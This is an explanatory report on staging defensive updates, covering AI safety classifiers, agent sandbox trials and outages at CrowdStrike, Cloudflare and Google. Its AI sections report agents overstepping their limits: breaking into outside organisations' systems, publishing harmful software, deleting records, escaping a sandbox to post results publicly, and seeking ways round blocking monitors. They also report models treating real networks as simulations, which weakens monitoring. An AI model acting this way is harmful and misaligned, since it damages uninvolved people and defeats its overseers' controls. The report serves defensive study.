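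In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial of a successor that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries. They compare this with the earlier trial's 0.38%, but the 2025 classifiers covered only chemistry, and that trial counted conversations, each of which can contain many queries. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so refusals probably fell by about a third on a like-for-like basis. The new system also needs only 3.5% as much computing as the older design.

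The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so the share of queries wrongly refused should be lower. But an average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate for a small group of users. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from a working biologist and the classifier refuses a fifth of those. Those refusals would make up only 0.02% of all queries, well within the 0.05%. This worry is realistic because Cunningham and colleagues found that one component of their system, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. Developers should therefore report refusals separately for groups whose legitimate work resembles the attack.

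Refusal rates on real traffic also differed from those on public data. The researchers had set two of their systems to each refuse 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a public dataset, so a test on that data would have suggested that they were equally disruptive. On real traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%.

### Why missed attacks are harder to count

Shadow mode can quickly measure how often the classifier would wrongly block requests, because ordinary traffic is plentiful. If the classifier flags 0.05% of the chatbot's million requests in an hour, engineers have about 500 cases to examine. The measured rate would vary by chance only between about 0.046% and 0.054%, unless a few persistent users produced most of the flags. Even six minutes of traffic would be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from 0.5%.

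Missed attacks leave no such record. Suppose the same million requests contain 20 real attacks and the classifier catches 15. The other five are among the more than 999,000 requests it passed. If reviewers read 10,000 of those at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

Developers therefore pay people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table shows what testers found in four systems. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the counts, assuming that attempts are independent.

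| System | Real queries refused | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on request and answer | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 9 (3 to 21) |
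| Final system | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk attacks per attempt, but the evidence that it misses fewer attacks is weak. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attempts were also not fully independent, because testers build on what they learn. In addition, the researchers changed the questions and payments between some trials.

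The result also depends on who attacks. No tester in the paid programme, which recorded 569,000 attempts, found a single method that worked on all eight questions against the third system in the table. Expert attackers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paid testers missed such methods because they were not skilled or well equipped enough.

Attackers also change their methods once blocking begins. In shadow mode their attacks still work, so they have no reason to adapt, and the classifier's catch rate reflects only attacks that haven't been adapted to evade it. A longer shadow run doesn't fix this. It gives a more precise estimate of false refusals, but the jailbreak keeps working in the meantime. A month of shadow mode makes sense for a planned upgrade. In an emergency, the developer could test the classifier on several weeks of stored traffic, run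 it in shadow mode for an hour or less, and then start blocking, with staff ready to review complaints and new attacks.

Staging a classifier's release by account risk makes more sense than starting with a random tenth of accounts, because an attacker could then simply move to an account without the classifier. For Astra, OpenAI applies a stricter refusal rule to accounts it considers higher risk, so the users most likely to attack face the strictest safeguard and most others avoid the extra refusals. OpenAI also retests every jailbreak found in earlier rounds to check that a new safeguard has not reopened an old gap.

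### Agents that reached real systems

The countermeasure may also be an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. A security team could use one to search a network for intruders, disconnect infected machines or write patches. Since a mistaken action could do serious damage, the obvious precaution is to test the agent in a sandbox replica. The trial is safe only if the replica is cut off from other systems, and informative only if the agent behaves there as it would outside. Reports from 2026 show that security teams cannot assume either condition holds.

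Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that a model had published. In another, a model copied user data from a real company and deleted records. The same outside partner built all four tests, so the failures of isolation were not fully independent.

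The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. No agent broke out of the sandbox, because this access already gave them a route outside. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which it credits partly to the vigilance of people outside the institute, one of whom refused to accept malicious code.

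OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model, built for very long tasks, that staff had told to report its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then used it to post the results on a public site. Earlier models had given up at the same point. Months of successfully containing one generation of models are therefore weak evidence that a sandbox will contain the next.

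These agents were solving attack exercises or research problems, not defending systems. In the Anthropic and AISI tests, the developers' usual filters were off, and some tasks had no solution within the rules, which may make a model more likely to break them. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how a defensive agent would behave in ordinary use. But a defensive agent needs similar skills, access to important systems and the persistence to keep working when something blocks it, so its testers must also find a way to contain it.

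The incidents also weaken the assumption that keeping the canary group small limits the damage from a trial, because an agent running on one machine can harm organisations that never agreed to take part. AISI's runs were not independent of one another, because later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left on a public site.

Incidents can also go unreported because nobody has searched the records thoroughly. Anthropic reported three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August and which revealed a fourth incident from January. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. AISI's agents began acting improperly on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped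 all the runs within an hour.

### Agents that mistake reality for a test

Even a perfectly sealed sandbox predicts an agent's real behavior poorly if the agent acts differently when it thinks nothing is real. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record and added stronger signs of reality, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system.

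Anthropic also showed nine models the records of three of the incidents, up to points just before the harmful actions, and asked whether the systems involved were real. Mythos 5.1 did best on two of the records, saying that the systems were real about 65% and 79% of the time. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 said so between 0% and 22% of the time. In the third record, the original model had correctly identified a real company, and almost all the models answered correctly nearly every time. The models were reading records of another model's work, so they might judge differently during their own. Anthropic suspects that models tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

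A defensive agent that mistakes a hospital's real network for an exercise could cause harm by disconnecting machines it would otherwise have left alone.

Testers can also make the opposite error of trusting what they see in a simulation, which is just as hard to avoid. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in an artificial environment and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have held back on a real network. Anthropic also warns that models may learn to recognise a test and behave better in it, which would make a dangerous agent look safe in a sandbox.

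OpenAI's results for Astra need the same caution. In simulated tests modelled on a real incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. If there had been 100 such tests, the true rate for Astra could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to situations Astra could not distinguish from the tests. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and it advises considering the results together with findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

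Shadow mode is less useful for agents than for classifiers. Each step of a long task depends on the result of the one before, so after the first unexecuted action the trial no longer shows what the agent would have done. Limited use with narrow permissions and close monitoring is a better check. OpenAI discovered this way that its long-running model evaded controls, a behavior its pre-deployment tests had missed.

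### Restoring access in steps

After that discovery, OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep instructions in mind during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the improper actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion but was still adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions.

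Replaying old failures is quick, but like testing a classifier on old attacks, it can't show how behaviour would change in response to the safeguard. Anthropic tried several monitors on three of its incidents. One that reviews transcripts after the event flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A blocking classifier from Claude Code would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of those of an unreleased research model. In limited reruns with blocking, Mythos 5 often looked for a way round the block.

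Larger pauses followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. It gave safety research priority in moving to more secure systems. It stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs, and restarted the largest run on 28 August.

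This order resembles a staged release that moves through kinds of work instead of groups of machines. OpenAI also gave its new monitoring a strict health gate. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm that they can't rule out in time can therefore interrupt legitimate work. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it watches.

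Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It resumed them under conditions set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before every evaluation, testers must check that the test environment is isolated and that the task can be solved. They should also let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access, and a monitor must end any run that goes out of bounds. Most of the reinforcement learning that Anthropic had paused had also resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk training tasks were still on hold pending manual review or a better classifier.

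OpenAI had to pause again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that the company strengthened its containment and had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from sandboxes. Engineers fixed the weaknesses, and training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

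No independent party had yet checked the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

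## Outages from defensive updates that reached every machine at once

A company whose countermeasures run on other organisations' systems is less free to pause them for repairs than an AI developer is to pause its own work, because customers depend on them all the time. Two such companies, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, caused three large outages in 2024 and 2025 with changes to their own systems. Both already released new software in stages, but the changes that failed were data and settings, which they sent out by a separate, much faster route without stages. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare (2026) have since added stages to that route.

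### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's machine to detect and block attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, the data that defines which behaviour the sensor looks for, skipped these stages, and the choice to stay behind did not cover it. According to Techstrong IT, CrowdStrike had been issuing 10 to 12 content updates a day, most of them to all customers at once.

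In February 2024, version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. Engineers write each detection rule by entering patterns in a template's fixed set of fields, and the sensor compares each pattern with a value from the machine's current activity. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) later established that the template had 21 fields but the sensor supplied only 20 values.

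For almost five months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st and last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20. It took whatever was in memory after the list and treated it as the address of a value, but the address was invalid. This part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

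The staged release of the sensor had put the mismatch on customers' machines without any sign of trouble, and no amount of soak time would have revealed it while every rule used the wildcard.

CrowdStrike had several reasons to trust the new rule, but all of them were weaker than they looked. Its automated tests of the template used 12 cases, every one with a wildcard in the last field. The template passed a stress test on 5 March, and four rules of the same type went out between then and 24 April and worked as intended. Before the July release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the template's written definition, which listed 21 inputs. The rule was correct by that definition, but nobody loaded it into a real sensor. Microsoft's certification of the sensor did not cover the rule, because its tests use the content files that are current when CrowdStrike submits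 a new sensor version.

Even if the four earlier rules had been a random sample, four clean results would be compatible with up to 53% of all such rules being faulty. They were not a random sample, because none had a pattern in the last field, so none was a relevant trial for a rule like the one that failed.

### Why the rollback could not reach crashed machines

CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that did not connect during that time were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, writes that the outage paralysed airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, among others,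 and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

Withdrawing the rule protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had, because the sensor had saved the faulty file on their disks. The sensor's kernel driver loads early when Windows starts, so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. A machine could crash again before downloading the corrected file. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* reported that CrowdStrike's published remedy was to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file.

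At 15 minutes per repair, fixing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published scripts to speed up the repairs. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors online had returned to about 99% of its level before the update, which was within the normal weekly variation of about 1%.

Remote rollback works only if a machine can start, connect and accept the old version. A vendor planning a staged release should therefore consider whether the worst fault would stop a machine from receiving a correction remotely. If somebody would have to visit the machine to fix it, the first stage should include no more machines than staff could repair by hand.

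### Cloudflare's oversized bot file

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a "feature file" that lists the traits it uses. Cloudflare's systems regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) defends the speed by saying that attackers change their tactics quickly.

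At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The change made a query return duplicate rows, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, exceeding the limit of the software on Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic. The oversized file made the newer version fail, and visitors received error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors.

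Engineers were making the database change gradually. The query ran every five minutes and gave a bad result only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, so each run could produce a good or a bad file. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' first errors, but engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. They sent out an old copy of the file at 14:30 and finished restarting the remaining services at 17:06.

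The November outage shows that staging a change does not limit its effects if another system passes them on to everyone. A health gate on the database would probably have let the change continue, because the database was working as intended. The damage occurred in a different system, which sent the database's output everywhere. To catch the problem at the source, the gate would also have needed to monitor the programs that used the database.

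### The December switch-off

On 5 December, Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall copies the body of each request into memory to look for attack code. To cover as many React sites as possible, the engineers began raising the size limit for these copies from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, releasing the change gradually.

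During the release, Cloudflare noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so Cloudflare switched it off at 08:47 UTC. It did this through its global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds rather than in stages (Cloudflare, 2025).

They used a killswitch, a command built to disable a misbehaving rule quickly. Staff had used it several times before and followed the written procedure, but they had never applied it to a rule whose action is to run another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then tried to process results that the rule had never produced, and returned an error. The bug had been in the code for many years.

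The fault affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of the web (HTTP) traffic that Cloudflare served, and nearly every request to their sites failed. Automatic alerts went off at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the errors stopped at 09:12, about 25 minutes after they began.

The reversal took one minute to send out, but most of the outage was the 21 minutes between the alert and the reversal. Cloudflare later acknowledged that in both outages its own security controls had kept staff from tools they needed. In November, customers who weren't already logged in were also unable to change their settings, because the login page for Cloudflare's control panel relied on another Cloudflare product that had stopped working.

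### What a first stage would have caught

All three faults appeared almost as soon as a vulnerable machine used the new data or setting, and they affected every machine of a particular kind, so even a small canary group could have revealed them. The table shows the estimated result if each change had gone first to a random group. For CrowdStrike, the group is 0.1% of the affected machines, with an hour's wait before wider release, as in the security vendor's schedule. For Cloudflare, it is 1% of servers, with an automatic rollback.

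| Change | Actual harm | Harm with a first stage | Protection delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike rule, July 2024 | 8.5 million machines | 8,500 machines | One hour without the new data on attacks |
| Cloudflare bot file, November 2025 | Most core traffic, on and off for about three hours | Up to 1% of traffic for about five minutes | Bot data about five minutes older |
| Cloudflare switch-off, December 2025 | 28% of HTTP traffic for 25 minutes | About 0.3% of traffic for about four minutes | None |

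CrowdStrike could have found the fault before the update reached any customers. The rule would have crashed a single Windows test machine running version 7.11 of the sensor, so a trial in a sandbox replica would have caught it within minutes. Releasing the rule first to the company's own Windows computers, as CrowdStrike already did with new versions of the sensor, would also have caught it.

If the rule had still reached a canary group of customers, a health gate that counted only error reports could have missed the worst possible fault, because a machine that crashes every time it starts may be unable to send a report. The gate also has to count machines that have stopped connecting. Laptops disconnect whenever people close them, but that is unlikely to explain thousands of machines disconnecting within minutes of an update.

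Waiting would have done little harm in this case. CrowdStrike wanted the rule to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and neither of its reports mentions an attack in progress that the rule would have stopped. The defect caused a longer delay, because rules that needed the 21st field could not run safely until customers had a corrected sensor, which CrowdStrike promised by 9 August.

A one-hour stage looks worthwhile for most other content updates too. At 11 a day, CrowdStrike would issue about 4,000 in a year. Suppose one of those has a fault as bad as July's. By the break-even calculation for a single stage, delaying a typical update by an hour would then be a mistake only if it let attackers compromise more than about 2,100 of the 8.5 million machines in that time. That seems very unlikely, but delaying an unusually urgent update could let them compromise more.

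With a staged release in November, the first group of servers would have failed as soon as they loaded an oversized file. Automatic rollback would have restored the previous file, and because only servers with the new file would have shown errors, the pattern would have pointed engineers to the cause much sooner. But the generator would have kept producing bad files, and each would have made the first group fail again until somebody stopped the generator. A simpler safeguard, having each server reject any file with too many features and keep the previous one, would have prevented even these failures. Visitors would have noticed nothing, and Cloudflare would have lost only some of the fine-tuning in its bot detection.

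The December change only turned off a test tool, so delaying it would not have left anyone less protected unless the firewall change had to wait for it. The estimate of 0.3% assumes that the first group is chosen at random, but Cloudflare releases software first to its employees' traffic and then to free customers. If few of them used both the older proxy and the managed rules, the December change could have passed those stages and failed only when it reached paying customers. A later stage would still have limited the damage, but a first group that included each combination of proxy and rules would have caught the fault sooner.

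### How CrowdStrike and Cloudflare changed their releases

CrowdStrike fixed the defect by correcting the number of inputs, adding a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and changing the validator. Engineers now test every new rule before release instead of relying on the test of its template. Rapid Response Content goes to a canary group and then to a series of larger groups, with a soak time after each. One of the company's executives told a congressional subcommittee that if a problem appears, CrowdStrike can roll the change back before it reaches more customers, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes*.

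CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes two more measures, for machines that a rollback can't reach. The sensor can detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to safe mode automatically, and a separate toolkit can repair machines that the usual connection can't reach. Both measures also reduce the damage to the canary group in a staged release.

Customers can also set their own schedules, with separate ones for test systems, office computers and critical infrastructure. CrowdStrike's technical documentation page *default_content_update_policy* lists the options. A customer can take each category of content early, at general release, or one to 72 hours after general release. Customers can also hold a category at a particular version, and can pause any category except the one CrowdStrike calls system critical.

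These controls let a hospital be more careful than a software company, but they also give each customer a reason to let others install updates first. If CrowdStrike still issues 10 to 12 updates a day, a customer that delays all of them by 72 hours is always 30 to 36 updates behind. Customers may also put only their test machines in the early group, which would then be less likely to reveal faults that depend on the software or workload of an important server. CrowdStrike says it now tests thousands of combinations of operating systems, hardware and other software in a laboratory, which should catch some of these faults.

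Cloudflare's repairs took longer. They began after the November outage, but the changes that might have contained the December fault were not ready. After the second outage, Cloudflare halted all network changes while it built better ways to limit and reverse them. It does not say whether urgent protections were exempt. If they were not, customers lost protection during the freeze, and outage reports do not include that loss.

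Two weeks later, Cloudflare published a plan to finish the main work by the end of March 2026, and on 1 May it announced that the work was complete. Before then, on 20 February, Cloudflare had another outage, in which some customers who bring their own internet addresses lost their routes to the internet.

The central part of the repair is a system called Snapstone. According to Cloudflare, it packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors its effects and rolls it back automatically if they are bad. The company had long released software this way. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes that software release process, in which automatic checks of a service's health control the release. For each service, a team must define in advance which measurements count as success, how fast the release may widen and what to do if it fails.

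Snapstone, Cloudflare's system for releasing changes in steps, can handle both a data file like November's and a switch like December's. Cloudflare says most of its internal configuration changes now go out in steps. Engineers can add other kinds of change to Snapstone when they recognise them as dangerous. The December outage shows the weakness of relying on that judgement, because the engineers had good reason to think turning off an idle test tool was safe. It would be safer to stage every change by default and require a reason for any exception.

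Cloudflare also changed its servers so that when they cannot read a new configuration file, they keep using the last good one where possible. The company calls this "fail stale". If there is no good configuration to use, the service either lets traffic through with reduced protection or stops it, depending on what its engineers chose beforehand. Letting traffic through keeps websites running during an accidental fault, but attackers who learned how to trigger the fault could use it to get past the filter.

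To reduce the delay in reaching its own tools, the company also built backup ways for staff to get into 18 important services in an emergency. More than 200 people practised using them in an exercise on 7 April 2026. The backups give staff access to repair tools, but staff still have to decide separately whether a repair should skip the release stages.

Cloudflare has been able to release changes often while staging them. In one week that spring, it started more than 50 releases of the system that runs customers' programs, each going to free customers first. One release often began before the previous one had reached everybody. Engineers can stage a countermeasure that changes several times a day in the same way, but they must be able to tell which of the overlapping changes caused a problem.

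### How Microsoft Defender stages daily updates

Microsoft faces the same problem with Defender for Endpoint, its security product for organisations. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two schedules. Monthly software and driver updates spend weeks in testing, then go to millions of devices inside Microsoft before any customer receives them. Updates to the data Defender uses to recognise attacks can go out several times a day. These move much faster but still go to internal devices first, then to customers who have asked for early access, and then gradually to the rest.

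Microsoft compensates for the shorter trials by letting daily updates change only the parts of Defender that run in user mode, outside the kernel. A crash there usually stops one program and leaves Windows running, so the device can still receive a correction. Microsoft says it can deal with problems through its cloud service within minutes.

A short trial will miss some faults, so this design is meant to keep those faults recoverable. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike did almost the opposite. Its most frequent updates went through the fewest stages, and a part of the sensor that ran in the kernel used those updates.

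Defender's large internal stage is also good at finding rare faults. By the rule of three, a clean trial on a million devices would put an upper bound of about three in a million on the rate of an immediate harm. That bound applies only to machines like Microsoft's own, which may include few of the old programs and unusual devices found in a hospital or factory. Microsoft does not say how large the stages for daily updates are or how long each one lasts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much protection customers lose while they wait. It lets customers apply daily updates less often on critical servers, and it advises caution when rolling back monthly updates on a large group of devices at once.

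### What Microsoft requires of other security vendors

Microsoft also made staged release a condition of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership with other security companies. Under the new rules in Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), partners must release updates gradually to successive groups of Windows machines, monitor the results, and test their incident response procedures. The rules apply to security product updates in general, so calling a change "content" or "configuration" does not obviously exempt it.

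The groups also have to be representative. David Weston, the Microsoft executive responsible for Windows security, said in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* that vendors should avoid false assumptions about location and hardware. He said dozens of vendors had met the requirements and others were still working on them. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, he said a company that can't meet them can't be a partner and loses access to the systems partners use. That is a serious threat to a company that sells Windows security software, but the requirements are a commercial condition, not a law.

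Microsoft's public rules contain few details. The membership criteria require companies to sign a non-disclosure agreement and meet "all program requirements", but do not specify a minimum soak time, a maximum size for the first stage, or whether a vendor may skip stages during an attack. That exception matters most for an emergency countermeasure. A vendor could satisfy the general wording with a schedule of ten minutes or a week.

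WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*, a public compliance statement, describes how one vendor follows the rule. Updates pass from internal testing to a controlled trial, then to WatchGuard's own systems and a small group of customers, and finally to everyone. If an installation fails partway through, the installer restores the previous version. Machines report whether the software has loaded, and staff can pause a release if too many report a failure. WatchGuard does not state how long each step lasts, and it says much more about testing installers and drivers than about testing its frequent detection updates.

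Microsoft also wants vendors to move their products out of the kernel, which would make more faults recoverable. About 100 companies belonged to the initiative in March 2026, and around a dozen were working closely with Microsoft on this change, according to Geller. The work was still at an early stage and could take years. Moving out of the kernel could also weaken protection. A security program in the kernel can stop a malicious process before it does anything, whereas one in user mode can detect the process only after it has started. Malware can also tamper with user-mode software more easily. The experts Geller interviewed all stressed the difficulties, and one thought some software would most likely stay in the kernel while other programs ran in user mode. In the meantime, many vendors will depend on staged release to contain faults that could stop a machine from starting.

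Microsoft has developed quick machine recovery, a Windows feature that can fetch a repair before the normal system loads when a machine fails to start. CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* reported that it was due for general release. The feature could replace much of the manual work of July 2024 if Microsoft has a repair ready and the machine can connect to the internet.

### Attacks stopped and faults caught out of sight

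Incident reports are good evidence of how a failure happened, because they contain internal records that outsiders would otherwise never see, but they are poor evidence of how often fast releases fail. Cloudflare's bot system would send out about 105,000 files a year at a rate of one every five minutes, and the public knows almost nothing about any of them except the few bad ones of 18 November.

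Some of those files probably stopped attacks that would have succeeded if the files had arrived an hour later. These attacks aren't counted in any incident report, and even Cloudflare would struggle to count them. It would have to know which attacks the old file would have let through, and attackers might have behaved differently if that file had still been in use. The harm from a fast release is easy to see when 8.5 million machines crash in one morning, while the benefit is spread over many customers who never learn that somebody tried to attack them.

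Successful staged releases are just as hard to see. When a health gate stops a faulty rule after 50 machines, the vendor fixes the rule and has little reason to publish a report. Engineers at other companies then cannot learn how often such gates work or how many of their alarms are false. A false alarm delays protection without causing an outage, so it leaves no public trace unless an attacker exploits the delay.

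Reports on large outages also over-represent immediate, widespread faults, because only those make the news within hours. A small canary group catches such faults best, so the estimates of 8,500 machines and 0.3% of traffic are close to the best that staging can achieve.

Vendors could fill part of this gap by publishing figures for all their countermeasures, including those that caused no trouble. The most useful figures would be the number of releases, how many releases were halted by a health gate, how many of those halts were justified, and how many machines were compromised while waiting for a release. The reports by CrowdStrike and Cloudflare contain none of these figures.

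## Harmful changes that passed a staged release

The outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare came from changes that skipped the usual stages, but a harmful change can also pass through every stage unnoticed. Most of the changes in this section were ordinary updates, not countermeasures. They still show what a limited release misses, and an emergency release with shorter soak times would be more likely to miss the same problems.

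### Google's quota check

Google Cloud rents computing services to other organisations. Its Service Control system checks each request, partly to make sure the customer has not exceeded its quota, the amount of a service it may use. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, an affected customer, includes Google's full report on the system's failure in June 2025.

On 29 May Google added a quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The code crashed if it read a policy (the record that sets a customer's limits) with unexpected blank fields. But that part of the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, so every region passed.

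At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google copies these policies around the world within seconds because quotas apply globally. Service Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region, then restarted and crashed again. In a shorter notice, Google (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products, along with Gmail, Drive and Meet. Rented machines that were already running kept working.

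Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They had turned off the faulty part everywhere within 40 minutes, using a "red button" switch included in the new code. All regions but one recovered within about two hours, and the last took three hours.

The trial did not include the policy change that triggered the crash. Adding regions would not have helped, since the code eventually ran in all of them without trouble until then. A longer trial could have worked by luck. If Google had kept the code in one region for two weeks, the policy change would have crashed only that region. But nobody knew that two weeks was the right length, and few emergencies allow such a wait. At an attack rate of 0.1% per hour, a security vendor that waited 14 days would lose about 285,000 of its million machines.

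Engineers could have supplied the trigger by loading a policy with blank fields into a sandbox replica. The test takes minutes, but somebody has to think of trying blank fields or use a tool that generates malformed policies.

Google promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. It says a flag would have exposed this fault in staging, because engineers would have switched the check on gradually, starting with internal projects. But if they had finished switching it on before 12 June, the blank fields would have caused the same outage.

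Google promised to spread policy data gradually, with time to detect problems. This is a stronger remedy because the data that triggers a failure would also be released in stages. Google also plans to let requests through when a quota check fails, which would probably cause nothing worse than some overuse.

### What triggers a dormant defect

New data triggered both Google's outage and CrowdStrike's sensor fault, and in both cases the faulty change had already passed a staged release. By the time such data arrives, the change is usually running on the whole fleet. The data reaches all of it at nearly the same moment, so the size of the earlier trial hardly matters and staging the original change no longer limits the damage.

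Other triggers reach each machine separately. Google Cloud reported an example involving a countermeasure, the safety filter for its Gemini models. On 27 February 2026, engineers changed the filter's configuration, after which certain requests reduced its capacity. Customers received overload errors for almost two hours, until engineers rolled the change back and added capacity. Google does not say whether it had staged the change, but it promised mandatory validation checkpoints in future releases.

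A canary group can catch this kind of defect if it receives enough requests. If 300 requests an hour would trigger the defect, a canary group with 1% of the traffic receives about three of them in an hour and has a 95% chance of receiving at least one. Catching a defect that is triggered only once a month would take a far longer trial.

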